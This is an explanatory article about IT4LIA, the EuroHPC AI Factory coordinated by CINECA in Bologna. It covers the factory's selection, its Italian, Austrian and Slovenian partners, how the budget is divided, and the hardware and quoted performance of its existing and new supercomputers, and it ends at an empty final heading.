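# IT4LIA: the EuroHPC AI Factory at CINECA in Bologna

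## What IT4LIA is and how it was selected

IT4LIA is a publicly funded centre in Bologna, in northern Italy, that offers computing power and expert help to people who build or use artificial intelligence. It is mainly for startups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in EU usage have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets. Researchers and public bodies can use it too. It belongs to a European network of "AI Factories", each of which is a supercomputer with a support service built around it.

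According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU body that selected it, IT4LIA has served European startups and SMEs since April 2025. It has done so chiefly through Leonardo, a supercomputer in use in Bologna since 2022. A new AI machine for the centre has been on order since April 2026. The centre specialises in agricultural technology, cybersecurity, weather and climate, and manufacturing. It also plans to help users in any field manage data securely, train staff and check that their projects comply with Italian and European rules on data and AI.

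The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is a legal and funding body through which the EU and participating countries, some of them outside the Union, buy supercomputers together. It dates from 2018 and had procured 12 machines by April 2026. EuroHPC JU reported in *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) that all its machines in operation appeared in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and that JUPITER in Germany made the top ten. EuroHPC JU leaves the housing and operation of each machine to an organisation called a "hosting entity".

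Italy's hosting entity is CINECA, a consortium founded in 1969 that now has 122 members: two ministries, 71 universities and 49 other public institutions. CINECA runs Italy's national supercomputers and coordinates IT4LIA. Most of the equipment is at the DAMA Tecnopolo, a research and data-centre site in Bologna formerly called Tecnopolo Manifattura. The site houses Leonardo and the data centre of the European weather centre, ECMWF. *First AI Factory arrives, largest EU investment in Bologna*, by the journalist Ilaria Vesentini, calls the area the country's largest concentration of supercomputing, built up over eight years.

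### What an AI Factory must contain

EuroHPC JU could not have set up such a centre before the summer of 2024, because its founding rules did not provide for one. The European Commission had announced in September 2023 that it would open the EU's supercomputers to AI startups that wanted to train models, but it needed a change in the law to do this on the scale it had in mind. Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732 of 17 June 2024 introduced the concept of AI Factories (EuroHPC JU, 2024) and took effect on 9 July.

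The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) defines an AI Factory as "a centralised or distributed entity" that provides a supercomputing service for AI. The word "distributed" allows for partners in other cities or countries. An AI Factory needs an AI-optimised supercomputer, or at least a section of a supercomputer set aside for AI, together with a data centre, dedicated access for AI users and specialised services. It must also attract people with the skills to use the machine. An AI-optimised supercomputer must be designed mainly to train large, general-purpose AI models and to support emerging AI applications.

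The services include help with algorithms, with testing and validating models, and with rewriting programs to run on many processors at once. The host must offer them through a "one-stop shop", so that a small company does not have to work out which office handles what. Only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI that accords with the Union's values are eligible for access.

Under the regulation, EuroHPC JU buys and owns each AI-optimised supercomputer. The EU pays up to half of the purchase price and up to half of the running costs, including services. The host country, or the group of countries behind the bid, covers most or all of the rest. The EU's share of the computing time matches its share of the total cost, so it can't exceed half. EuroHPC JU may transfer the machine to the host in return for its remaining value, sell it or scrap it, but no earlier than five years after it passes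 its acceptance test.

### From the call to the announcement

With the law in place, EuroHPC JU added AI Factories to its work programme on 26 July 2024 and opened two calls on 10 September. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Calls* (2024), one was for organisations that already hosted a EuroHPC supercomputer and wanted to build an AI Factory around it. The other was for those that wanted an AI Factory together with a new AI machine or an AI upgrade to an existing one. Italy wanted a new machine, which only the second call covered. Applicants under either call could also request an experimental platform, a smaller system for trying out new technology.

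The calls were to stay open until the end of 2025, with a cut-off about every three months. The first was on 4 November 2024, eight weeks after the launch, which favoured countries that had plans ready. EuroHPC JU capped the EU's contribution at €200 million per new or upgraded supercomputer, though it could give somewhat more if funds were left over. It offered much less for setting up and running an AI Factory, up to €15 million over at most three years, which suggests that hardware makes up most of the cost.

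For AI-optimised machines, the regulation added five selection criteria to the existing ones:

- a data centre nearby, or a very fast connection to one
- the host's plans for serving startups, researchers and other AI users, and its ability to carry them out
- the experience of the team that would run the service
- plans for working with other AI Factories and EU initiatives
- the host's capacity to train and attract skilled people

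Bologna had an obvious strength on the first of these, and CINECA could point to its record with Leonardo on the third.

Italy bid with Austria and Slovenia as partners. CINECA coordinated the bid as hosting entity, with the backing of Italian ministries, agencies and research institutes (Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry, *EuroHPC JU*, 2024). An independent panel of experts evaluated the seven proposals submitted. Finland, Luxembourg, Sweden, Germany, Italy, Greece and Spain led the proposals, according to the Commission notice on Kurzy.cz, *Commission receives seven proposals for AI Factories*.

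On 10 December 2024, EuroHPC JU announced that it had selected all seven first-round applicants. The panel could have turned down a weak proposal, so selection shows that Italy's bid met the standard, but not that IT4LIA beat a rival.

The Commission's press release, which the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY) reprinted, lists the AI factories' names, hosts and partner countries. ANSA's *One of the EU's first AI factories is Italian* (2024) describes the computer each site was to use.

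| AI Factory | Host and location | Partner countries | Computer planned in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT4LIA | CINECA, Bologna, Italy | Austria, Slovenia | New AI-optimised supercomputer |
| LUMI AIF | CSC, Kajaani, Finland | Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway, Poland | New AI-optimised supercomputer, plus an experimental platform |
| HammerHAI | University of Stuttgart, Germany | None | New AI-optimised supercomputer |
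| Meluxina-AI | LuxProvide, Bissen, Luxembourg | None | New AI-optimised supercomputer |
| MIMER | University of Linköping, Sweden | None | New AI-optimised supercomputer |
| BSC AIF | Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, Spain | Portugal, Romania, Türkiye | Upgrade of MareNostrum 5, plus an experimental platform |
| Pharos | GRNET, Athens, Greece | None | Daedalus, a EuroHPC machine already on its way |

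The seven together represented an investment of €1.5 billion. About half was to come from the EU, with the Digital Europe programme contributing to the computers and the Horizon Europe research programme to the services. National funds would supply the other half. The September calls had foreseen at most €980 million of EU money for all rounds combined. On those figures, the first round took up about €750 million, or three-quarters of the maximum.

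The sites were to be running in 2025 and 2026. The law firm Akin noted in *EuroHPC Selects First Sites for AI Factories in Europe* (2024) that they were expected to more than double EuroHPC's computing capacity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wanted the initiative to become a reality within the new Commission's first 100 days, according to Silicon Republic's *EU selects seven locations for AI factories in Europe* (2024).

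### What Italian officials promised

That week, Vincenzo Colla, councillor for economic development in Emilia-Romagna, the region around Bologna, told Vesentini that of the seven AI Factories, Bologna's was "the first in Europe in terms of size, computing capacity and investment". He put the investment at €430 million and said the machine would be operational by 2026.

The claim about money is plausible but can't be confirmed from the published figures. A budget of €430 million would be almost 29% of the €1.5 billion total and twice the average for the seven. But the other six would share the remaining €1.07 billion, so one of them could have a larger budget, and Vesentini's article doesn't give their budgets. The claim about capacity was a forecast, since none of the five new supercomputers existed yet. EuroHPC JU launched the tender for Bologna's in October 2025 and signed the contract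 on 22 April 2026. Colla had expected the machine to be running by 2026.

IFAB Foundation's *IT4LIA AI Factory* (2025) also promised a fourfold gain in computing power for standard applications and a fortyfold gain for AI work. FBK Magazine, published by the Bruno Kessler Foundation, a research institute that takes part in the project, described the future machine as "among the most powerful in the world" and traced the strategy behind it to 2017. CINECA's *IT4LIA AI Factory* focused more on use, saying the centre would bring AI developers together with potential customers such as public administrations and small firms.

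Antonio Zoccoli, who headed both the National Institute of Nuclear Physics and the foundation that runs Italy's national supercomputing research centre, told Vesentini that Italy had allocated about €1 billion to advanced computing in recent years, including the new infrastructure. Fabio Pammolli, president of AI4I, was more cautious and said it would be a challenge to connect manufacturers, startups and research units with the new machine quickly. Building a base of industrial users seems a harder test of the project than the machine's size, since a large computer can be bought with one contract.

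### The network in 2026 and the Gigafactories

IT4LIA was one of the first seven AI Factories. In March 2025 EuroHPC JU selected six more, in Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland and Slovenia, with a combined national and EU investment of about €485 million, according to the European Commission's *Το δεύτερο κύμα εργοστασίων τεχνητής νοημοσύνης αναμένεται να προωθήσει την καινοτομία*. Both of Italy's partner countries in IT4LIA therefore gained their own AI Factory three months after joining the one in Bologna. A third round on 10 October 2025 added sites in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

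That made 19 AI Factories, and the number was the same in April 2026. By then there were also 13 "AI Factory Antennas", smaller national centres that rely on the computers of an AI Factory elsewhere. Colla's comparison covered only the first seven AI Factories, so it does not show where IT4LIA ranks among the 19.

A further amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/150, took effect in January 2026 and allows EuroHPC JU to support "AI Gigafactories", a separate class of larger sites for training and running the most advanced models. Virkkunen said in Bologna in June 2026 that they would be four times as powerful as the largest AI Factories, according to a report from the newspaper *Il Resto del Carlino* in Zazoom's *Tecnopolo candidato a ’casa’ dell’Ia Potrebbe ospitare una Giga Factory* (2026).

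EuroHPC JU opened the tender for up to seven AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Euronext reported that this was two more than first planned, because many EU countries had shown interest. CorCom's *AI Gigafactories, l’Ue apre la gara* (2026) put the funding at up to €10 billion from public sources and at least €20 billion from private investors. But Alina Maria Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) counted only about €1 billion as committed, and Digitalic's *Gigafactory AI, l'Europa apre il bando da 30 miliardi* (2026) noted that part of the public share depends on the next EU budget.

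Brussels moved the deadline for bids from 12 November 2026 to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the report appeared three weeks before the original deadline and consortia of this size have little reason to file early.

Bologna was an early favourite for one. During Virkkunen's visit in June, Anna Maria Bernini, Italy's research minister, said that the Italian candidacy "starts from here" and that "we have already done it". The tender had not opened yet, so she cannot have meant a formal bid. OlbiaNotizie's *AI, Urso*, an Adnkronos report from the same month, described a likely team coordinated by CINECA and AI4I, with the energy company Eni and the defence company Leonardo (unrelated to the supercomputer) as main partners. Adolfo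 Urso, the industry minister, said only that work was in progress. By 2 August, according to Radiocor's *AI*, Urso said that Italy had put itself forward and that he expected the EU's decision in the first part of 2027.

By October the plan had shifted towards the state-linked companies, and perhaps away from Bologna. Zazoom's *Gigafactory nasce un'alleanza tra grandi aziende italiane per un progetto europeo sull'AI* (2026) reported that the government had held two meetings with the heads of firms including Eni, Enel, Leonardo, Snam and Terna. Gianluca Zapponini's *Ecco perché la Gigafactory italiana per l'AI* (2026) named Genoa as the possible site. The consortium did not yet exist, and its members still had to draft the document due in Brussels by 3 December. These reports describe preparations for a single national bid, with no separate one from Bologna. Italy would compete with Germany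 and a joint Spanish and Portuguese bid for one of the larger Gigafactories.

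## The partners and the division of costs

Nineteen organisations in three countries take part in IT4LIA, 16 of them Italian. Some bring money, some do the work and several do both.

EuroHPC JU formally notified CINECA of its selection on 16 December 2024. On 5 February 2025, CINECA, the Emilia-Romagna region and other parties representing Italy signed a memorandum of understanding on the project's aims, according to a later draft agreement from the region.

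### The Italian partners

EuroHPC JU lists seven Italian co-funders, and Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *European AI Factories* (2024) counts CINECA as an eighth. *AI Initiatives in Italy*, by Battaglieri and Elia of the National Institute of Nuclear Physics (INFN), instead sorts participants by task into "implementers" and "partners". The table combines these lists.

| Participant | What it is | Co-funder | Place in the project |
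|---|---|---|---|
| CINECA | University computing consortium | Yes | Coordinator and hosting entity |
| Ministry of University and Research | National ministry | Yes | Funder |
| ACN | National cybersecurity agency | Yes | Implementer |
| Emilia-Romagna | Regional government | Yes | Funder, working through ART-ER |
| INFN | Physics research institute | Yes | Funder |
| ItaliaMeteo | National weather agency | Yes | Implementer |
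| AI4I | National institute for AI in industry | Yes | Implementer |
| Bruno Kessler Foundation (FBK) | Research institute | Yes | Implementer |
| ICSC | National supercomputing research centre | No | Implementer |
| ART-ER | Emilia-Romagna's innovation company | No | Implementer |
| IFAB | Foundation for big data and AI | No | Implementer |
| Bologna, Modena and Reggio Emilia, Turin, Sapienza | Universities | No | Partners |
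| Confindustria | Employers' federation | No | Partner |

The co-funders don't all contribute equally. In *AI Factories and High Performance Computing*, Scipione (2026), CINECA's director of high-performance computing, credits the ministry and ACN with funding the project and describes the others' support as "additional contributions", without giving amounts. EuroHPC JU names only the ministry as Italian co-financier of the new supercomputer.

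CINECA has the largest job, since it must install the supercomputer and run the infrastructure around it. It has about 1,000 employees and an annual budget of about €130 million, according to *The Italian HPC and AI infrastructure for Science and Innovation*, a set of slides by CINECA's Bassini (2025). IT4LIA's total budget is more than three times CINECA's annual budget. Under Bassini's plan, either CINECA provides the cloud service in kind or an outside company supplies it, so part of CINECA's contribution may be services instead of cash.

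AI4I, which three Italian ministries set up in 2024, is responsible for services to businesses. In the institute's December 2024 announcement, its president, Fabio Pammolli, said it was ready to be the "implementing entity" for all these services (AI4I). One of its tools is System User Knowledge, an online platform where companies that need an AI application can find companies that make one. A company can also post a problem as a "challenge" and invite proposals. Under the platform's terms, AI4I offers it free through IT4LIA until 31 March 2028 and may charge an annual fee after that. AI4I and MADE, a centre that helps manufacturers adopt new technology, have also agreed to promote each other's services until December 2027.

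Other implementers cover particular sectors. FBK works on AI for farming and food, where it already coordinates AgrifoodTEF, a European network for testing new technology. ItaliaMeteo is to help develop weather and marine applications. ACN's expertise matches IT4LIA's cybersecurity specialism, though the lists of participants don't specify ACN's tasks.

ICSC leads the work on data services and training. It is a foundation of 25 universities, 12 research institutes and 14 private partners, so it brings in many organisations that don't appear in the table. INFN contributes money, but its own researchers don't list it among the implementers. INFN also has its own large data centre at the Bologna site, which processes particle physics data.

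The universities' role is less clear. The University of Bologna has assigned its departments of legal studies and computer science to the project. Including the legal department makes sense because the centre promises to check users' compliance with AI law. CINECA can reach companies through Confindustria's local branches. Eric Pascolo of CINECA, for example, presented IT4LIA to firms through the Bergamo branch.

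ART-ER is the contact point for companies, laboratories and public bodies in Emilia-Romagna and is supposed to interest them in using the AI Factory.

### Austria and Slovenia

The partner countries are Austria, represented by Advanced Computing Austria (ACA) and the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), and Slovenia, represented by ARNES, its academic and research network. IT4LIA AI Factory mentions a contribution from both countries in a 2026 leaflet, but neither the leaflet nor Scipione's slides specify the amount or whether it is in cash.

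It is also unclear what Austria and Slovenia get in return. Users anywhere in Europe can apply to EuroHPC JU for time on its supercomputers, so Austrian and Slovenian companies would have had access to the EU's share of the Bologna machine anyway. Any special benefit would have to come from the rest of the machine's time, or from joint work on services. The announcements don't say how the three countries will divide that time or that work.

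Austria and Slovenia each won an AI Factory in March 2025, which made them less dependent on Bologna. ACA and AIT now help with IT4LIA while also leading the Austrian factory, AI:AT, and running its centre in Vienna. ARNES similarly works on both IT4LIA and the Slovenian factory, SLAIF. GOV.SI's *Slovenia among the digital giants* (2025) announced a new supercomputer for SLAIF. IZUM will host it with ARNES and the Jožef Stefan Institute, in a data centre that ARNES is building at a hydropower site, according to the University of Maribor's *Slovenian AI Factory*.

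Neither country left IT4LIA as a result. The European Commission's *Piano d'azione per il continente dell'IA* (2025) still listed Austria and Slovenia as members of the Bologna consortium a month after their own wins, and EuroHPC JU named ACA, AIT and ARNES again when it signed the contract for the new machine in April 2026. Staying could help with capacity, because one of AI:AT's stated aims is to redirect users to other AI Factories when its own computer is full (EuroHPC JU), and Bologna's machine should be much larger than Vienna's. Vindobona's *Vienna as Europe's AI hub* put the cost of Vienna's at €50 million, including five years of operation, while the contract for Bologna's alone is worth almost six times as much.

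### The total budget

According to FBK and AI4I, Italy and EuroHPC JU were each to pay half of the €430 million announced in December 2024. Battaglieri and Elia break this down as €400 million for a new supercomputer and €30 million for AI services and applications.

These figures are exactly twice the EU's caps of €200 million for a supercomputer and €15 million for setting up and running an AI Factory. The 2024 budget therefore looks more like the most that Italy could spend and still expect the EU to pay half than like an estimate based on prices.

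The funding arrangement for services has not changed. The EU pays for them through a Horizon Europe research grant, no. 101234224, separate from the money for the machine. The grant is worth €15 million, the maximum, and runs for 36 months from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2028, according to the University of Bologna's *IT4LIA*. The start date fits the month IT4LIA began serving companies. AI4I promises its platform free of charge only until the grant's end date, so continuing the services at the same level after that will require new funding or user fees.

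EuroHPC JU signed a €290 million contract covering the supercomputer's purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance. The EU pays half, €145 million, through its Digital Europe Programme. Battaglieri and Elia put the supercomputer's cost at €400 million, which is €110 million more than the contract.

Running costs are the most likely explanation. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking amends its Work Programme* (2024) announced a grant for them, separate from the purchase and the services grant. The contract includes maintenance, but CINECA will also need electricity, cooling and staff. Officials budgeted for Vienna's machine this way, combining the purchase and five years of operation in one figure.

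Bassini's slides from September 2025 support this reading. They list €430 million for the IT4LIA project but only €300 million of capital spending ("Capex") for the AI Factory's computing system. If services cost €30 million, about €100 million remains for everything else. That would be €20 million a year over five years, which doesn't seem unreasonable for a large supercomputer.

This is a reconstruction, however, because Bassini doesn't say what the remaining money is for and EuroHPC JU's contract announcement doesn't mention the €400 million. Italy may also have originally hoped to buy a more expensive machine and reduced the plan before the tender opened in October 2025. Bassini's €300 million figure shows what CINECA expected a month before the tender, but not what it planned when it applied in 2024.

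The reported total has also changed. *The national infrastructure designed for Science and AI for innovation* (Bassini, June 2025) gives €400 million for the project, perhaps because it leaves out services or rounds the figure. The 2026 leaflet gives about €420 million, €10 million less than in 2024, again in equal shares from the European Commission and the Italian government. The contract was also €10 million below Bassini's figure for capital spending, which may explain the decrease, but the totals are so rough that the match could be a coincidence.

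Taking the leaflet's total, the budget would break down as follows.

| Item | Total | EU half | National half | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer, including maintenance | €290 million | €145 million | €145 million | Contract of April 2026 |
| Services | €30 million | €15 million | €15 million | EU grant is confirmed; national half inferred from the total |
| Remainder, probably running costs | About €100 million | About €50 million | About €50 million | Inferred by subtraction |
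| Whole project | About €420 million | About €210 million | About €210 million | Leaflet of 2026 |

Only the first row and the EU's €15 million for services are backed by a signed contract or grant. Together they come to €305 million, a little under three-quarters of the total.

### Emilia-Romagna's contribution

Under the draft agreement between Emilia-Romagna and CINECA, the region would pay CINECA up to €3.5 million to fund services, and CINECA would add €500,000 in kind. The region's payment would be less than 1% of IT4LIA's budget, but if it counts towards the €15 million national half of the services budget, it would cover almost a quarter of that half.

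The region published the text in its official bulletin with the signatories' names and the project code left blank. The text therefore shows what the two sides intended, but not that they signed it or that any money has been transferred.

Under the draft, CINECA first sends the region an operational plan with a timetable, a list of activities and a model call for selecting small companies to receive services. The region has 30 days to approve it, or longer if it wants changes. CINECA would then get the money in three instalments:

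- €500,000 once the region has approved the plan and CINECA has submitted a first progress report
- up to €1.5 million for costs that CINECA has actually incurred, after its annual report
- the balance after a final report and a full account of spending, which would be €1.5 million if CINECA had received the maximum until then

The region would pay each instalment within 90 days of receiving the documents. It would reimburse only costs, so CINECA could not make a profit.

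In return, CINECA would have to provide services worth €3.5 million to users in Emilia-Romagna by the end of 2027. Eligible users include companies with their headquarters or a branch in the region, public administrations, and the regional network for digitalisation. In effect, the region would be paying to guarantee its own users a minimum level of service from a programme that serves the whole country.

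Reaching that minimum is separate from justifying the costs. CINECA would measure its services to companies by the values entered in Italy's national register of state aid, where a free service counts as a subsidy. The result would therefore depend partly on the price CINECA assigns to an hour of computing or a day of advice, and a high price would let it meet the target while providing less help.

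The draft's checks on this are fairly weak. A steering group of CINECA, the region and ART-ER would assign the work, approve the budget and recognise the costs. A separate group would assess CINECA's reports, but its members would come from the region and ART-ER, which also helps deliver the project. The region could carry out its own checks at any time, and either side could withdraw with 30 days' notice for important reasons of public interest. The two could agree to extend the deadline, but could not amend the agreement to raise the region's €3.5 million limit.

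## The new supercomputer and the machines already in use

The supercomputer covered by the €290 million contract will join four other machines. IT4LIA AI Factory (2026) lists these as Leonardo, its upgrade LISA and the GAIA cloud, all in Bologna, and Megaride in Naples. IT4LIA's users depend on these four until the new one opens.

### Leonardo, LISA, GAIA and Megaride

Leonardo is by far the largest of the four. Its main section has 3,456 nodes (the individual computers that make up a supercomputer), according to Cineca's *HPC Annual Report 2024/25*. Each node has four NVIDIA A100 graphics processors (GPUs), for a total of 13,824. GPUs carry out many simple calculations at once and do most of the computation in AI. A second section of 1,536 nodes has only conventional processors. The GPU section entered full production in summer 2023 and the second section at the start of 2024.

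Italy's president inaugurated Leonardo a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so CINECA ordered it without knowing how much demand for AI computing would follow. CINECA calls its choice of NVIDIA chips "very far-sighted". It argues that Finland's LUMI, which uses AMD chips, was less effective at meeting that demand, and that Spain's MareNostrum 5 had relatively few GPUs. CINECA is judging its own purchase, but the argument helps explain why IT4LIA could start serving companies a year before it had ordered a new machine.

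Leonardo fell from fourth in the TOP500 in November 2022 to tenth in early June 2026. Later that month, LineShine in China entered the list in first place and a new system at the energy company Eni entered in sixth (TOP500, 2026).

LISA is an extension of Leonardo for AI. It has 166 servers with eight GPUs each, or 1,328 GPUs in total. In *Italy Drives Industrial Renaissance With NVIDIA AI*, Ruiz identifies them as Hopper chips, one generation newer than Leonardo's. A fast network joins all the servers, so a single training job can spread across them. The €50 million investment includes operation and support.

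When EuroHPC JU signed the contract for LISA in May 2025, it planned to deploy the upgrade later that year, according to its *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Awards Contract for LISA* (2025). But LISA was not inaugurated until 11 June 2026, and users were due to get access during the summer, according to *Inauguration of SOL, a New Quantum Computer Together with LISA* (2026).

GAIA is a cloud, where users rent virtual machines that keep running for as long as they need them. This makes it a better place than a supercomputer for a database or a public website. Bassini lists 420 nodes with conventional processors, about 120,000 cores, and 80 nodes with GPUs. There are only 160 GPUs, and they are smaller models, the L40S and A30, according to Cineca's *Galileo 100 Evolution*. GAIA is therefore better suited to preparing data and running finished applications than to training large models. In Bassini's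 plan, users also enter the AI Factory through GAIA and work in the cloud, while the supercomputer behind it runs the heavy jobs.

Megaride is the only one of the four outside Bologna. The cybersecurity agency ACN and the research ministry launched it, and CINECA runs its data centre on the engineering campus of the University of Naples Federico II. Bassini describes a cloud section with 40,000 cores and 100 GPUs, plus a larger section for AI. Like LISA, Megaride was inaugurated before it entered service. CNR's *Inaugurato a Napoli Megaride, il nuovo supercalcolatore dedicato alla cybersicurezza* (2025) dates the inauguration to 27 June 2025, and Bassini's timetable from that September appears to put the start of full production in December.

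### From tender to installation

EuroHPC JU opened the tender for the new machine in October 2025 and received five bids, according to its official award notice, *IT4LIA AI-Optimised Supercomputer* (2026). EuroHPC JU chose the winner on 16 March 2026 and concluded the contract on 14 April, eight days before announcing it. The contract runs until April 2032, and its 72-month term is four years longer than that of the EU grant for IT4LIA's services.

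E4 Computer Engineering, an Italian company from Scandiano, near Reggio Emilia, won the contract jointly with Dell's Italian subsidiary. E4 led the bid and will assemble the system, which Dell manufactures. E4's was the only bid from a small or medium-sized company. The price matched the buyer's estimate exactly, so the bidders probably competed on how powerful a system they could offer for a fixed sum.

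CINECA already knew the suppliers from the upgrade that became GAIA. E4 won that contract with Dell and the storage company VAST Data, as insideHPC's *CINECA Selects E4 Computer with Dell and Vast for Galileo 100* (2024) reported. This familiarity should make it easier to connect the new machine to the cloud in front of it, though the new contract is a much larger job.

EuroHPC JU's page about IT4LIA gave the original date as the beginning of 2026, and Cineca repeated it in its annual report. This was no longer realistic because the tender opened only in October 2025. Bassini had already shown a later timetable in September, apparently with a contract in January 2026, installation from June and full production in November.

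The contract came three months later than that. On 11 June 2026, EuroHPC JU described the new system as "currently being deployed" and named ACN alongside the research ministry as an Italian co-funder. The contract was only eight weeks old, so "deployed" may have meant preparing the site more than installing computers. This statement is the latest official news of the installation.

Two comparisons give a rough idea of when the machine might open. Bassini allowed ten months from contract to full production, which would now mean February 2027. LISA took 13 months from contract to inauguration, which would mean May 2027. LISA is much smaller, but it had to fit into a supercomputer that was already running, so it isn't clear which is harder to install.

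It is unclear from the November 2026 TOP500 whether the machine is already running. The top ten had not changed since June, but the new machine might not have ranked that high even if it were running, because the list ranks computers by a type of calculation at which AI machines are comparatively slow.

### How the machine is built

The basic unit is NVIDIA's GB200 NVL4, a liquid-cooled node with NVIDIA Grace processors and four GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper. Each GPU has about 186 gigabytes of fast memory, based on NVIDIA's figures for a pair, compared with 64 on each of Leonardo's GPUs. An AI model's parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns, commonly take up two bytes each, so one node could hold a model with about 370 billion parameters. Training the same model would take several times as much memory and therefore several nodes.

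Within a node, the GPUs exchange data over very fast direct links. NVIDIA also sells a larger version, the NVL72, that joins 72 GPUs this way. Barcelona is buying some of both. The larger version works better for the biggest models, whose parts must exchange data constantly. Bologna's choice of the smaller version seems reasonable for a centre with many users, since most will have jobs that fit on one or a few nodes.

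Data travels between nodes over Quantum-X800 InfiniBand, a network also from NVIDIA. When many GPUs train one model, each works on a different batch of data. They must all combine their results before the next step, so a slow network would leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

VAST Data supplies the storage. Its platform gives all parts of the machine access to the same data, so users don't need separate copies for preparing data, training and running the model. Bassini planned for more than 100 petabytes (100 million gigabytes), about as much as Leonardo has, but EuroHPC JU's contract announcement doesn't give the capacity.

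A separate section is for inference, or running a model after training. It uses accelerator chips from the Dutch company Axelera AI and processors designed by the European firm SiPearl. Germany's HammerHAI will also have Axelera chips, according to BeBeez. EuroHPC JU's description of the section doesn't give its size or speed.

The new machine differs most from older supercomputers in its software. Traditionally, users submit a job to a queue, wait until enough nodes are free and then collect the results. This "batch" system keeps the machine busy, but it is awkward for experimenting interactively or keeping a chatbot available all day. The new machine will offer both batch scheduling and Kubernetes, a program widely used in commercial clouds. Kubernetes starts packaged applications, restarts them if they fail and adds copies when demand rises. It can also keep different customers' applications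 apart on shared equipment. EuroHPC JU expects this to make it easier for companies to start using the machine, since their staff often know Kubernetes but have never used a supercomputer.

This partly answers an early criticism. Responding to the first seven selections, Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, called it "disappointing" that AI Factories were tied to traditional computing centres instead of to companies with experience of running large AI systems, and guessed that they would turn out to be "traditional supercomputers with AI branding". Bologna's hardware is clearly designed for AI, but CINECA will have to show that it can go beyond offering Kubernetes and run a reliable commercial-style service on it at this scale.

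### Why the published speeds differ

Officials and suppliers have given different figures for the new machine's performance: 40 times Leonardo's for AI, over 50 exaflops, and over 160 exaflops. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that. The figures differ mainly because they refer to different kinds of calculation.

Precision makes the largest difference. Weather models and other simulations usually store each number in 64 bits (FP64). AI models can work with less precise numbers, so training often uses 16 bits (BF16) or 8 (FP8), and inference can use as few as 4 (FP4). Halving the bits from 16 to 8, or from 8 to 4, doubles a Blackwell chip's speed.

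"Sparsity" can double the quoted speed again. If two out of every four numbers in part of a model are zero, the chip can skip them, and the manufacturer counts the skipped work as done. Most models don't have this pattern unless their developers create it, so the "dense" speed, which doesn't count skipped work, is a better guide for most users.

NVIDIA (2026) gives the machine "over 8,000 GPUs", 82 exaflops for training and 164 for inference, but doesn't state the precision. Its specifications list a maximum of 20 petaflops per GPU, with FP4 and sparsity. If the inference figure assumes this maximum, the machine would require 8,200 GPUs. The table uses that number and takes its dense FP8 and BF16 speeds from *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a summary of the specifications.

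| Type of calculation | Peak per GPU (petaflops) | Peak for 8,200 GPUs (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 20 | 164 |
| FP4, dense | 10 | 82 |
| FP8, sparse | 10 | 82 |
| FP8, dense | 5 | 41 |
| BF16, dense | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| FP64 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

So the same machine's speed could be given as 164 exaflops or a third of an exaflop. EuroHPC JU's "more than 160 Exaflops" is the highest of the possible figures.

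Bassini gave the figure of "over 50 exaflops" at FP8 in September 2025, before the tender. It probably assumed sparsity, because the same slide gives LISA 5 exaflops, which its 1,328 chips can reach only with sparsity. On that basis, the machine on order, at 82 exaflops, is well above the plan.

IFAB Foundation published the still older factor of 40 after the selection in December 2024, without defining it. Lockwood lists the planned machine at 40 exaflops on HPL-MxP, a test that solves a large set of equations with mixed precision, so the two figures may be related. A standard A100 has a peak of about 0.31 petaflops in dense BF16, which gives Leonardo about 4.3 exaflops. The new machine would be almost five times as fast in dense BF16. The ratio approaches 40 only if one compares the new machine's sparse FP4 speed with Leonardo's dense BF16 speed. An inference service that can use FP4 might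 get much of that gain, but a team training a model in BF16 would not.

IFAB also promised four times Leonardo's power for "standard applications". If that meant FP64 simulations, the machine on order will fall short, because its third of an exaflop is only about 1.3 times the 250 petaflops that Bassini gives for Leonardo. Some programs will speed up by more than that because the new chips have faster memory.

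All the speeds in the table are theoretical peaks, and real programs run slower. Eni's new supercomputer, for example, has a peak of 861 petaflops but reached 571.5, about two-thirds of that, in the TOP500 test. No one has published a measured speed for Bologna's machine.

### The number of GPUs

NVIDIA's count can be checked against Luxembourg's MeluXina-AI. That system uses the same type of node from the same suppliers and will have 1,008 GPUs and over 20 exaflops, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). This is again about 20 petaflops per GPU, so 160 exaflops in Bologna would take about 8,000 GPUs.

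The prices differ more, at about €35,000 per GPU for Bologna's contract and about €79,000 for Luxembourg's €80 million contract. Bologna may have received a discount for a large order, Luxembourg is spreading its machine over two sites, and the contracts may include different amounts of storage and maintenance. LISA cost about €38,000 per GPU, so Bologna's price is plausible.

EuroHPC JU promised "over 20,000 GPUs" across Leonardo, LISA, GAIA and the new machine. The first three have 15,312, so the new machine needs about 4,700 to meet that figure. With 8,000 in the new machine, the total would pass 23,000, but for now the site is well short of 20,000. The total is also a poor measure of capacity, because one of the new GPUs can do about as much BF16 work as eight of Leonardo's.

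The new machine will be large for an AI Factory. HammerHAI will have about 850 GPUs, and Sweden's Mimer will have 400. But Cineca reports that the Finnish-led project has a slightly larger budget, so the regional councillor Vincenzo Colla was probably wrong to call Bologna's investment the largest of the first seven.

### What it could train

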